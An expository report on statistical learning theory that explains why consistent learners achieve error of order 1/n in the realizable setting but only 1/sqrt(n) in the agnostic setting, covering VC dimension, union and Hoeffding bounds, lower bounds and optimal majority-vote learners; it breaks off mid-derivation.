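# Why zero training error gives 1/n generalization rates in realizable learning but not in agnostic learning

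## Realizable and agnostic learning: the definitions and the two rates

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies rules fitted to examples. A program receives labeled examples, picks a rule that predicts the label, and uses it to label new cases. The theory bounds how often the rule will be wrong on new cases, given the number of examples and the set of rules the program could have picked. In the simplest setting, binary classification, every label takes one of two values, such as spam and not spam.

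How many examples the program needs depends heavily on one assumption. Suppose it picks from a fixed list of rules, and some rule on the list is always right. Then it needs on the order of 1/ε examples to bring its error rate down to ε. Without that assumption, the most it can aim for is to come within ε of the best rule on the list, and the number rises to the order of 1/ε². At ε = 0.01 that means 100 examples against 10,000, and both figures then grow with the length of the list. For a list of N rules, Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs*, gives explicit sample sizes: ln(N/δ)/ε examples are enough in the first case and 2·ln(2N/δ)/ε² in the second, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 rules and δ = 0.05, the formulas give these numbers:

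| Target ε | Some rule is always right | No such assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2,120 |
| 0.01 | 991 | 211,933 |
| 0.001 | 9,904 | 21,193,270 |

Each further digit of accuracy costs ten times as many examples in the middle column and a hundred times as many in the last.

### The basic terms

A *data source* is an unknown probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is a case and y is its label. It generates the n training examples and all test examples independently. A classifier h is a function that assigns a label to every x. Its *true error* L(h) is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the data source, and its *training error* is the fraction of the n training examples it mislabels. A learner can compute the training error from the sample but has to estimate the true error, because the distribution is unknown.

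The *hypothesis class* H is the set of classifiers we compare the learner with, and the designer chooses it before seeing the data. H might contain every classifier that divides a plane with a straight line, or every classifier that a network can produce with different weights. The *best-in-class error*, L*, is the lowest true error of any classifier in H. The *excess error* of a classifier is its true error minus L*.

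The most natural learning method is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which outputs a classifier in H with the lowest training error. If H contains a classifier with zero training error, called a *consistent* classifier, ERM returns one. ERM is a *proper* learner because its output always belongs to H. An *improper* learner may output any function, such as a majority vote among several members of H.

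A problem is *realizable* if L* = 0, meaning that some classifier in H is always right on this data source. In the *agnostic* setting, we assume nothing about L* or how the labels arise, and the goal is a small excess error. L* can exceed zero for two reasons. The labels may be noisy, so the same x can come with different labels and no function of x is always right. Or the class may be *misspecified*, meaning that the best possible classifier for the data source lies outside it. For example, suppose a source draws x uniformly between 0 and 1 and, without noise, labels it positive exactly when x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If H consists of intervals, the problem is realizable. If H consists of thresholds, which label x positive when it is at or below some cut-off, the best choice is to label everything negative, and L* = 0.2. Realizability therefore depends on both the data source and the class.

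The guarantee is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. According to *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025), an algorithm PAC-learns H if for every ε and δ there is a sample size beyond which, for every realizable data source, its output has true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows an error of ε because a finite sample rarely determines the perfect classifier, and a failure probability of δ because a random sample can be unrepresentative. In the agnostic version, the data source can be any distribution, and ε bounds the excess error instead. An algorithm that meets the agnostic requirement also meets the realizable one, because excess error and true error are equal when L* = 0.

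Because of the order of the quantifiers, the sample size may depend on ε, δ and H, but the same size must work for every data source, including the hardest. Sutherland notes that this makes the definition extremely worst-case, and that knowledge about a particular source can lead to better bounds.

### Where the two settings came from

The realizable setting has two origins. *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (Chervonenkis, 2015) describes the first, a problem without probability that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked on in Moscow in autumn 1962. A teacher labels objects using one of N known rules, and the learner eliminates every rule that disagrees with the labels. Vapnik and Chervonenkis hoped that about log N well-chosen objects would always leave a single rule, much as a few weighings find a counterfeit coin. They found a simple counterexample with N − 1 objects, one rule for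 each object that accepts only that object, and one more rule that accepts nothing. If the teacher uses the last rule, each labeled object eliminates only one other rule, so the learner has to see all N − 1 objects.

In March 1963 they began to assume that a random source supplied the cases, and they let the learner settle for any surviving rule whose error was small. A sample of size (ln N − ln η)/κ was then sufficient, which is the table's ln(N/δ)/ε with κ for ε and η for δ. They called a method that makes no errors on its training set an algorithm "with full memory", a phrase that came from their colleague Lyudmila Dronfort, according to Gammerman and Vovk (2015) in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*.

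Leslie Valiant approached learning from the theory of computation. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he asked which classes of Boolean formulas a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. The learner could draw random positive examples of the concept and, for some classes, query an oracle about cases of its choosing. The target formula always belonged to the class. A single parameter h replaced both ε and δ. The error had to be at most 1/h with probability at least 1 − 1/h, and the running time had to be polynomial in h and the size of the problem.

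Kearns, Schapire and Sellie later chose the word "agnostic" in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994, expanded from a 1992 conference paper). They objected that practitioners seldom know anything about the function they are trying to approximate. They chose a word whose root means "not known" because the designer gives up the belief that nature has "a simple or succinct explanation". Much of their framework came from David Haussler, who had already generalized Valiant's model along statistical lines. Their agnostic PAC model still assumed that some function determines every label, but allowed that function to be anything. The current definition also lets the label be random given x. They kept the assumption that examples are independent, which also holds in the rest of this report.

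Their main concern was computing time, and many of their results were discouraging. Finding a near-best classifier can be intractable even for simple classes such as conjunctions of Boolean variables. The two rates account only for the number of examples, so a learner may have enough data to identify a good classifier but no practical way to compute it.

### Many classifiers, one sample

Both sample sizes in the table contain N because the learner looks at the data before choosing a classifier. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the training error is an average of n independent trials, so we can use elementary probability to bound how far it is likely to be from the true error. That argument doesn't apply directly to the classifier that ERM returns, because ERM chooses it for its low error on the same sample.

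In the summer of 1965, Chervonenkis argued over this point with Yakov Khurgin, a professor in Moscow. Khurgin and his student Loginov had calculated that about 300 observations bring a learner within 10% of the best rule and about 10,000 within 1%, with no restriction on the rules. The second figure is just 1/ε² with ε = 0.01. Khurgin reasoned that an estimate valid for any fixed rule must also be valid for the rule the algorithm picks. Chervonenkis replied that the chance of meeting someone with syphilis at random in Moscow is tiny, but that it is much greater in a venereal clinic, which is also in Moscow, and that searching for the best rule is like visiting the clinic. He and Vapnik also had explicit examples, even with linear rules, in which an acceptable result required an arbitrarily long training sequence.

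The standard fix is the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If each of N classifiers has probability at most p of looking much better on the sample than it really is, the probability that at least one of them does is at most N·p, and this covers whichever one the learner picks. Because p shrinks exponentially as n grows, the required sample size grows only logarithmically with N.

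The sum is useless for an infinite class, such as the thresholds on a line, which include one for each cut-off. But on a sample of n points, all thresholds with cut-offs between the same two neighboring points give the same labels. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, therefore counted the different labelings that a class can produce on n points. For thresholds the count is n + 1.

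The *VC dimension* d of a class summarizes this count. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, or *shatter*. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but with two points they cannot make the right-hand one positive and the left-hand one negative, so d = 1. Intervals can pick out both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but with three points no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so d = 2. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give the interval example in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, the 1989 article that connected the concept with Valiant's model. They also show that half-spaces in k dimensions have d = k + 1, that a finite class of N members has d at most log₂ N, and that the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite dimension.

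A class of VC dimension d can produce at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

labelings on n points, where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j points out of n. For n ≥ d ≥ 1 this sum is at most (en/d)^d, which is a polynomial in n. Intervals reach the bound exactly: on 100 points they produce 5,051 labelings, out of roughly 10³⁰ conceivable ones.

The proof is by induction on n. Each labeling of the first n − 1 points extends to the last point in one way or in both, so the total equals the number of labelings of the first n − 1 points plus the number that extend both ways. The labelings that extend both ways cannot shatter d points, because adding the last point would then give d + 1 shattered points. By induction, the first number is at most the bound for dimension d and the second is at most the bound for dimension d − 1. Adding these bounds term by term gives the formula.

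A class either produces all 2ⁿ labelings for every n, or the number it produces grows no faster than a polynomial in n. Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced this in 1968 with an exponent one larger than necessary, and Norbert Sauer published the best possible form in 1972. Saharon Shelah also has a claim to the result. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) repeats a story from Sauer that Shelah asked his colleague Micha Perles for a proof, Perles supplied one, and both men then forgot about it and went through the same exchange again.

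### Realizability and a perfect training score

Realizability depends on the data source and the class, not on the sample drawn, whereas zero training error describes how one classifier fits one sample. They are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

Training error commonly stays above zero on a realizable problem when the algorithm is weak or is stopped early. The perceptron, a classical method for finding a separating line or plane, cycles through the examples and adjusts the line after every mistake. If a separating line exists, the perceptron eventually finds one, but Blumer and colleagues point out that this sometimes takes exponential time. If it is stopped before then, its classifier still makes training errors, even though the problem is realizable and linear programming would have found a perfect fit.

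For the opposite case, let the labels be fair coin flips independent of x, and let H be the class of all finite unions of intervals. Every classifier then has true error 1/2, so L* = 1/2. But if no point occurs twice, a learner can fit a sample of any size by putting a tiny interval around each positive example. An exact fit to every training example, whether or not its label is correct, is called *interpolation*.

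A small class can also reach zero training error when L* > 0, if the sample is small. Suppose a threshold determines the labels, except that each label flips with probability 5%. Krishnamurthy calls this the random classification noise model, and here L* = 0.05. In a sample of ten examples, the chance that no label flips is 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, and the true threshold then has zero training error.

In a realizable problem, the perfect classifier makes no mistakes on any sample, with probability one. So if exact ERM returns a classifier that errs on even one training example, the problem is not realizable. Zero training error does not prove that the problem is realizable, and how strongly it supports that conclusion depends on how n compares with the size of the class.

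### The two rates

For a class of VC dimension d, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, set out what ERM achieves in each setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constant factors,

- in the realizable setting its true error is at most (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n;
- in the agnostic setting its excess error is at most √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

Ignoring the logarithm and the δ term, the two rates are d/n, the *fast rate*, and √(d/n), the *slow rate*. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, they are 0.001 and about 0.032. Using 100 times as much data divides the fast rate by 100 and the slow rate by 10. Setting each rate equal to ε and solving for n gives d/ε and d/ε², which have the same dependence on ε as the opening figures, with d replacing the logarithm of the number of rules.

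Better proofs could not make either rate much faster. Sutherland proves that for d ≥ 2, every n > d/2 and every learner, there is a realizable data source on which the error exceeds (d − 1)/(32n) with probability greater than 1/100. Without realizability, the corresponding lower bound on the excess error is √(d/(320n)), with probability at least 1/64. These bounds match the upper bounds up to constants and the factor ln(n/d). Proper learners cannot avoid that factor on the worst classes and data sources, but some improper learners can.

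Finite VC dimension d is necessary and sufficient for a class to be learnable in the realizable setting, and the same is true in the agnostic setting. ERM learns every such class in both settings. If n is at most d/2, then for every learner some realizable source produces an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, so the existence of a perfect classifier does not ensure low error when the sample is too small for the class.

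Blumer and colleagues compare the two kinds of bound for half-spaces and call the agnostic setting's 1/ε² bound the more robust one, though it requires more examples. With that many examples, the observed error rate of any half-space is an accurate estimate of its true error, even when noise or a badly chosen class means that no half-space fits the data. They add that results of Vapnik's allow smaller samples when the chosen classifier's observed error rate is low, even if it is not zero.

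## Why a perfect fit gives an error of order 1/n

A classifier with a sizable true error is unlikely to classify many examples without a mistake. The 1/n rate follows from this after two adjustments, one for the learner choosing its classifier after seeing the data and one for classes with infinitely many classifiers.

### One classifier, fixed in advance

A single classifier with true error greater than ε labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all n correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). At ε = 0.01, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 37% for 100 examples, 0.7% for 500 and 0.004% for 1,000.

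The error ε and the sample size n appear in the exponent only as the product εn, so ten times as many examples can rule out an error one tenth as large with the same confidence. The error bound is therefore of order 1/n.

To turn the inequality into a test, we find the true error ε at which a run of n examples without a mistake has probability 5%. Solving (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05 gives ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to ln(20)/n, or 2.996/n. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for confidence bounds breaks down here. It adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, and with no failures both the estimate and its standard error are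 zero. Hanley stated the rule in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* presents it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof of safety. After 50 such operations, the complication rate could still be nearly 6%.

Suppose engineers freeze a spam filter, run it on 1,000 new emails from the data source, and find no mistakes. If its true error rate were 0.3% or more, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be at most 5%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 emails, all classified correctly.

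The engineers have to freeze the filter before anyone looks at the test emails. If they adjust it until it gets all 1,000 right, the rule of three no longer applies, because they used the emails to select the filter. This is the same reason Chervonenkis gave Khurgin.

### Choosing from a finite list

Wu's lecture slides *Learning Theory* describe a contest in which a billion people each submit a random function. With binary labels, each submission matches n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. On 20 examples, about 950 of the billion will have a perfect score. On 30 examples the expected number is just under one, and on 50 the chance that even one submission is perfect is below one in a million. Every submission has a true error of 1/2, so the winner's perfect score on a short test is not evidence of a low true error.

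The union bound gives the general calculation. Let H have N members, and call a classifier *bad* if its true error exceeds ε. There are at most N bad classifiers, and each is consistent with the sample with probability at most e^(−εn). The probability that at least one bad classifier is consistent is therefore at most N·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (ln N + ln(1/δ))/n.

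With probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent classifier in H has true error at most this ε. Wu credits the theorem to David Haussler (1988). Realizability is needed only to guarantee that at least one consistent classifier exists.

For example, let H contain a million classifiers, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Then ln N = 13.8 and ln(1/δ) = 3.0, so the bound is 16.8/10,000, or about 0.17%. (Without realizability, the bound is on excess error and is about 5.9%.) For a single classifier chosen before seeing the data that makes no errors on the same sample size, the bound would be 0.03%, so choosing from a million candidates raises it by a factor of less than six. Going from a million candidates to a trillion adds another 13.8 to the numerator, which raises the bound to 0.31%.

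Vaughan, Lloyd and Mathew (2010), in *The Unrealizable Case*, call bounds of this form Occam's razor bounds, because a smaller class needs fewer examples. A larger class has more rules that happen to fit the sample without being close to the truth. The paper compares two classes of rules on k yes-or-no features. A *monotone conjunction* requires a chosen subset of the features to be present, so there are 2ᵏ of them, and ln N grows in proportion to k. With 100 features, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error is 0.72%. The class of all Boolean functions has 2^(2ᵏ) members. With only 20 features, ln N is about 727,000, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1% would take about 73 million examples, although only about a million distinct inputs exist.

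### Infinite classes and the second sample

For an infinite class, we have to apply the union bound to labelings instead of classifiers. Labelings of the training sample alone can't distinguish consistent classifiers with low true error from those with high true error, because all of them label the sample correctly. These classifiers differ only on points outside the sample.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis got around this by adding a second sample of n examples from the same source, which exists only in the proof. Schapire and Rao (2019), in the Princeton course notes *COS 511*, call it the ghost sample and use it as a finite stand-in for the true error. The argument has four steps.

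1. Suppose some bad classifier h is consistent with the training sample. The second sample is independent of the first, so h makes more than εn mistakes on it on average. If n is at least 8/ε, it makes at least half that many with probability at least 1/2. The probability that a bad consistent classifier exists is therefore at most twice the probability of a *lopsided* classifier, meaning one that makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εn/2 on the second.

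2. Pair the first example of one sample with the first example of the other, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, flip a fair coin and swap the two examples if it lands tails. All 2n examples come independently from the same source, so the swaps leave every probability unchanged. Now hold the 2n examples fixed, so that only the coins are random.

3. Consider one classifier that makes k mistakes on the 2n points. It looks perfect on the first half only if all k mistakes land in the second half. If both members of some pair are mistakes, this cannot happen. Otherwise the mistakes lie in k different pairs, and all k coins have to fall the right way, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. A lopsided classifier has k at least εn/2, so the probability is at most 2^(−εn/2).

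4. Two classifiers that label the 2n points identically make the same mistakes on them. The union bound therefore needs one term per labeling, however many classifiers the class contains. If the class produces at most M labelings on 2n points, the probability that some classifier is lopsided is at most M·2^(−εn/2).

Together the steps show that a bad consistent classifier exists with probability at most 2M·2^(−εn/2). Setting this equal to δ, as Schapire and Noarov (2019), in *COS 511*, do in the next lecture, gives

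ε = (2/n)·(log₂ M + log₂(2/δ)).

Apart from constants, this is the finite-class bound with M in place of N. By the labeling count from the previous section, M is at most (2en/d)^d, so log₂ M is at most d·log₂(2en/d), and the error of every consistent classifier is at most of order (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. If the VC dimension is infinite, M can be as large as 2^(2n), which makes log₂ M equal to 2n. The bound is then larger than 4, which is vacuous because an error rate is at most 1.

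The next table gives the limits at δ = 0.05 for a fixed classifier, a class of a million classifiers, and a class of VC dimension 10.

| Examples | One frozen classifier | Best fit from a million | Any perfect fit, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.7% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.17% | 2.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.017% | 0.33% |

In the first two columns of limits, ten times as much data divides the limit by exactly ten. In the last column, the first tenfold increase divides the limit by about 7.4 and the second by about 8.0, because the factor log₂(2en/d) grows with n.

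Sometimes that factor comes from the method of proof and not from the class. For thresholds on a line, d = 1 and the formula gives a limit of about 0.4% at n = 10,000, but a direct argument gives a much smaller one. A consistent threshold errs only between its own cut-off and the true one. If that interval has probability greater than ε, then the interval of probability ε next to the true cut-off, on the side of the learned one, contains no examples. There is one such interval on each side, and each is empty with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the error exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives a limit of ln(2/δ)/n, or 0.037%, with no logarithm of n.

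### A lower bound from rare points

No learner, proper or improper, can improve on the d/n rate in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved this in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989), using a data distribution with one common point and many rare ones.

We choose d points that the class shatters, give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. In a sample of n = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, the expected number of draws that hit a rare point is 8εn = (d − 1)/4. With probability of more than 7%, the sample contains at most half of the rare points.

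Because the class shatters the points, every labeling of the missing ones agrees with some classifier in H, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which labeling is right. If the true labeling is random, the learner gets each missing point wrong with probability 1/2. At least half of the rare points are missing, so on average it mislabels at least a quarter of them, and its expected error is at least 2ε. Its error is never more than 8ε, the total weight of the rare points, because it can always get the common point right. Together, these two bounds imply that the error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7. So, averaged over the random labelings, the learner's error exceeds ε more than 1% of the time, and the same must be true for at least one particular labeling.

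Solving for ε gives ε = (d − 1)/(32n), as in the previous section. With d = 11 and n = 10,000, each of the ten rare points has probability 0.000025 and about a 22% chance of appearing in the sample. The source depends on n because a larger sample requires rarer points.

The constants in the lower bound are small, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues wrote that they had made no serious attempt to optimize them. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the coefficient by a factor of 8/3. They also quote an older lower bound on the average error, (d − 1)/(2en) times a factor close to 1, or about 0.018% for d = 11 and n = 10,000. At the same sample size, the upper limit for a consistent classifier with d = 10 was 2.6%, so the theory leaves a wide range for the actual error.

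The ln(1/δ) term is also unavoidable. Suppose two classifiers in H differ only on a region of probability a little more than ε. With probability about (1 − ε)ⁿ, no example falls in that region, and the learner can do no better than guess between them. Blumer and colleagues used this argument to derive a lower bound of ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) on the number of examples needed. Combined with the d/n bound, this gives a lower bound on the error of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n. The upper bound for consistent classifiers is of order (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

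For some classes the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant. One example is the class of conjunctions in which each of k variables may appear plain, negated or not at all. It has 3ᵏ members and VC dimension at least k. The finite-class bound on the error is (1.1k + ln(1/δ))/n, and the lower bound is also proportional to k/n, so any consistent learner is optimal up to a constant. For half-spaces the bounds still differed by a logarithmic factor, and Ehrenfeucht and colleagues ended by asking whether, if computing time doesn't matter, every class has a learner that needs only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

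### How consistency can cost a logarithm

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had already shown that a consistent learner cannot always achieve this. Their counterexample uses the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a person must buy to complete a set of u different cards when each packet contains one random card. The answer is about u·ln u. The last few cards take most of the packets, because by then nearly every new packet contains a duplicate.

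Suppose the data source draws uniformly from u points, all labeled negative. The class, from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1962 counterexample, has one classifier for each point that labels only that point positive, and one that labels everything negative. Its VC dimension is 1 because no classifier labels two points positive. A learner that always picks a single-point classifier can fit the sample perfectly as long as some point is missing from it, and its true error is then 1/u.

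If n = 10,000 and u = 1,383, then u·ln u is almost exactly n. The expected number of missing points is about one, and the probability that at least one is missing is about 63%. When that happens, the stubborn learner has an error of 1/1,383, or 0.072%, which is ln u ≈ 7.2 times 1/n. This ratio grows like the logarithm of n. *Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes the version for any d, in which the classifiers may label up to d points positive and the domain has about n/ln(n/d) points.

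A sensible learner would choose the all-negative classifier here, so the example applies only to some consistent learners. Removing that classifier from the class extends the result to every proper learner. Suppose each remaining classifier labels exactly one point positive, and the source draws uniformly from all the points except the positive one. Every label in the sample is then negative. The learner must name one point as positive, and the right one is among the points it has not drawn. If the sample also missed other points, the learner cannot tell them from the right one. With 1,384 points and 10,000 examples, even the best guess is wrong about 37% of the time, averaged over the positions of the positive point, and a wrong guess gives an error of 1/1,383. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) generalizes the construction using *hollow stars*. A hollow star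 is a set of labeled points that no classifier in the class fits, although changing any one label makes a fit possible. If a class has hollow stars of unlimited size, there are arbitrarily small values of ε at which proper learners cannot avoid the logarithmic factor.

An improper learner can label every point negative until it sees a positive example, even though no classifier in the class does so. It errs only if the sample misses the positive point. If that point has probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so by the argument for a single classifier, the learner's error is of order 1/n.

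### Removing the logarithm

For the general case, one early candidate was the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, an improper learner whose average error over random samples is at most d/(n + 1). Its error on a few samples could still be much larger. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can greatly exceed its average, guarantees only an error of at most d/(δn) with probability 1 − δ. At δ = 0.001, this bound is 1,000 times d/n, whereas the lower bound only adds ln(1/δ) ≈ 6.9 to d. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm's error matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In 2023, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy disproved this by constructing classes and sources on which one version of the algorithm has an error of order d/(δn) with probability δ.

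Majority voting among consistent classifiers was the approach that worked. Hans Simon made the breakthrough in 2015, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) explains the central idea. Let h be a classifier with true error r, and let g be consistent with a sample S of n examples that is independent of h. The probability that both are wrong on a random point is r times the probability that g is wrong given that h is. About r·n of the points in S fall where h errs, and g labels all of them correctly, so the ordinary bound for consistent classifiers applies within that region, with r·n examples in place of n. Multiplying that bound by r shows that the probability that both are wrong is at most of order d·ln(r·n/d)/n. The logarithm now contains r·n, which is much smaller than n.

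Suppose h is itself an ordinary consistent classifier, with r of order (d/n)·ln(n/d). Then r·n/d is about ln(n/d), and the chance that both err is of order (d/n)·ln ln(n/d). When n/d = 1,000, ln(n/d) is 6.9 and ln ln(n/d) is 1.9. Simon's simplest scheme divides the data into three blocks, trains one classifier on the first block, another on the first two and another on all three, and takes a vote. Larger votes replace the double logarithm with a triple one, and so on, but the constants grow. The resulting bounds are nearly optimal but never quite reach d/n.

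Hanneke eliminated the remaining factor by choosing heavily overlapping training sets recursively. The algorithm splits its data into four quarters and calls itself three times. Each call subdivides the first quarter further and keeps two of the other quarters whole, leaving out a different one each time. Each call produces a group of classifiers that never used the quarter it left out, while all the classifiers in the other two groups fit that quarter perfectly. Simon's argument then applies with a whole group's majority vote as h and any single classifier from another group as g. By induction over the levels of the recursion, the error is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ, which answers the question from 1989 for every class of finite VC dimension.

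Hanneke's recursion is slow because it needs about n^0.79 training sets, each containing a constant fraction of the data. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, notes that it has had little practical impact and proves that bagging, a method already used in practice, does just as well up to constant factors. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, draws random resamples from the training data with replacement, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Larsen showed that 18·ln(2n/δ) resamples are enough, each with between 2% and 100% as many examples as the original sample. For n = 16,384 and δ = 0.05, that is 242 resamples, compared with 2,187 training sets for Hanneke's recursion.

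Bagging was harder to analyze than the method it simplifies, because any moderately large collection of resamples includes almost all of the data, leaving no sizable block unused by a whole group of classifiers. Larsen first compared the vote with an average over all possible resamples, which depends only on the training data, and studied how large a majority of the voters is right at a typical point.

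### Three classifiers are enough

Aden-Ali and colleagues studied a majority vote of three classifiers, the smallest useful number because two that disagree have no majority. They split the sample into three equal blocks, ran the same consistent learner on each, and output the majority vote. They proved that the vote's average error is of order d/n. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, their bound had an extra double logarithm, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (June 2026).

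Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the sets of points on which the three classifiers err. The vote is wrong at a point only if at least two of the classifiers are wrong there, so its true error is at most

P(E₁ ∩ E₂) + P(E₂ ∩ E₃) + P(E₁ ∩ E₃).

The blocks share no examples, so the three error sets are independent. Each may have a probability as large as (d/n)·ln(n/d), but their overlaps are much smaller.

In the coupon example, suppose each classifier labels as positive only the first point, in some fixed order, that is missing from its own block. A block of 3,333 examples misses each of the 1,383 points with probability about 9%, so every classifier almost certainly mislabels one point. But any given pair of classifiers chooses the same point only about 5% of the time. If all three choose different points, the majority correctly labels everything negative. The average error of the vote is about 0.010%,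 which is 1/n, compared with 0.046% for the same learner trained once on all 10,000 examples.

The general proof for the average error works point by point. For each point x, let p(x) be the probability, over random blocks of m = n/3 examples, that the learner's classifier errs at x. One classifier's average error is the average of p(x) over the data source. Two classifiers trained on independent blocks both err at x with probability p(x)², so their average overlap is the average of p(x)².

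Aden-Ali and colleagues sort the points into groups by p(x), which is between 2⁻ⁱ and 2·2⁻ⁱ in group i (so between 1/2 and 1 in group 1). They bound the probability w that a random point belongs to group i. A block has about w·m examples in the group, so the average error within the group is at most of order d·log(w·m/d)/(w·m) by the ordinary bound for consistent classifiers. That average is also more than 2⁻ⁱ, because p(x) exceeds 2⁻ⁱ throughout the group. Together, these bounds imply that w is at most of order i·2ⁱ·d/m.

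A point in group i adds at most 4·2⁻²ⁱ to the overlap, so the whole group adds at most on the order of i·2⁻ⁱ·d/m. These terms shrink quickly as i grows, and they sum to a constant times d/m. For a single classifier, the same estimate is i·d/m per group, which doesn't shrink. Points with a small chance of error can be numerous enough to produce the logarithm together, but squaring that chance makes their contribution negligible.

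A guarantee for nearly every sample, not just on average, requires bounding higher powers of the overlap. The q-th power of P(E₁ ∩ E₂) is the probability that q new points all land in both error sets. When the blocks are independent, the average of this power equals the average, over the q points, of the squared probability that one error set contains them all. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy add the points one at a time and bound the chance that the next one lands in the error set given that the earlier ones did. This shows that the q-th power averages at most (62,400·(d + q)/m)^q. Markov's inequality with q about ln(1/δ) then gives the theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

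Rawal first found a longer proof. The two then used GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, to explore alternatives, and one of its attempts led to the point-by-point recursion.

The separation of the blocks is essential. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that the error of Simon's three-classifier scheme, which uses nested training sets, does include the double logarithm on some classes. In their example, the classifier trained on the first block and the one trained on the first two blocks make the same mistakes.

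Because of the factor of 10⁷, the theorem shows how the error scales but is no use for computing a numerical limit on it. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 130 million. The bound for a single consistent classifier is smaller at every sample size that anyone could collect, because its logarithm would have to reach about five million to offset the theorem's larger constant. The theorem also doesn't imply that voting helps on a typical problem. The logarithm it removes appears only for some classes and sources, and only when the learner chooses badly among the consistent classifiers.

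*The optimal information complexity of VC Learning* (Hanneke and Wang, October 2026) recovers the d/n average error in the realizable setting for a randomized vote of five classifiers, by measuring how much the vote's mistakes reveal about which examples were in the training set. In the agnostic setting, ERM's worst-case rate has no such logarithmic factor to remove, although improper learners do better than ERM when L* is small but positive (*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, 2026).

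## Why the agnostic rate is 1/√n

When the training error is zero, we only need to bound the probability that a bad classifier makes no mistakes on n examples. In the agnostic setting, every classifier in H may make mistakes, and ERM returns one that makes the fewest on the training set. To bound its excess error, we need to know how much a classifier's training error can differ from its true error. Training error is an average of n independent trials, so this difference is of order 1/√n.

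### From training error to excess error

For a fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the training error is off by more than t:

P(|training error − true error| > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove Hoeffding's inequality by applying Markov's inequality to an exponential. Let Z be the training error minus the true error. For any λ > 0, P(Z ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λt)·E[e^(λZ)]. Because the examples are independent, the expectation splits into n factors, each at most e^(λ²/(8n²)). This exponent has a λ² term but no linear term because each example's contribution to Z has mean zero. The resulting bound, e^(−λt + λ²/(8n)), is smallest at λ = 4nt, where it equals e^(−2nt²). Applying the same argument to −Z bounds deviations below the mean, which gives the factor of 2.

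For a perfect fit, the exponent was −εn. In the agnostic case, n multiplies t², the square of the deviation, so ruling out a deviation one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many examples.

The union bound extends the inequality to all N classifiers in a finite class. The probability that any of them deviates by more than t is at most 2N·e^(−2nt²), and setting this equal to δ gives

t = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)).

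With a million classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, t is about 3.0%. For a single classifier chosen in advance, it would be 1.4%. A class has the *uniform convergence* property if a large enough sample brings every classifier's training error close to its true error at once, whatever the data source.

Let ĥ be the classifier that ERM returns and h* the best in the class. If no training error is off by more than t, then

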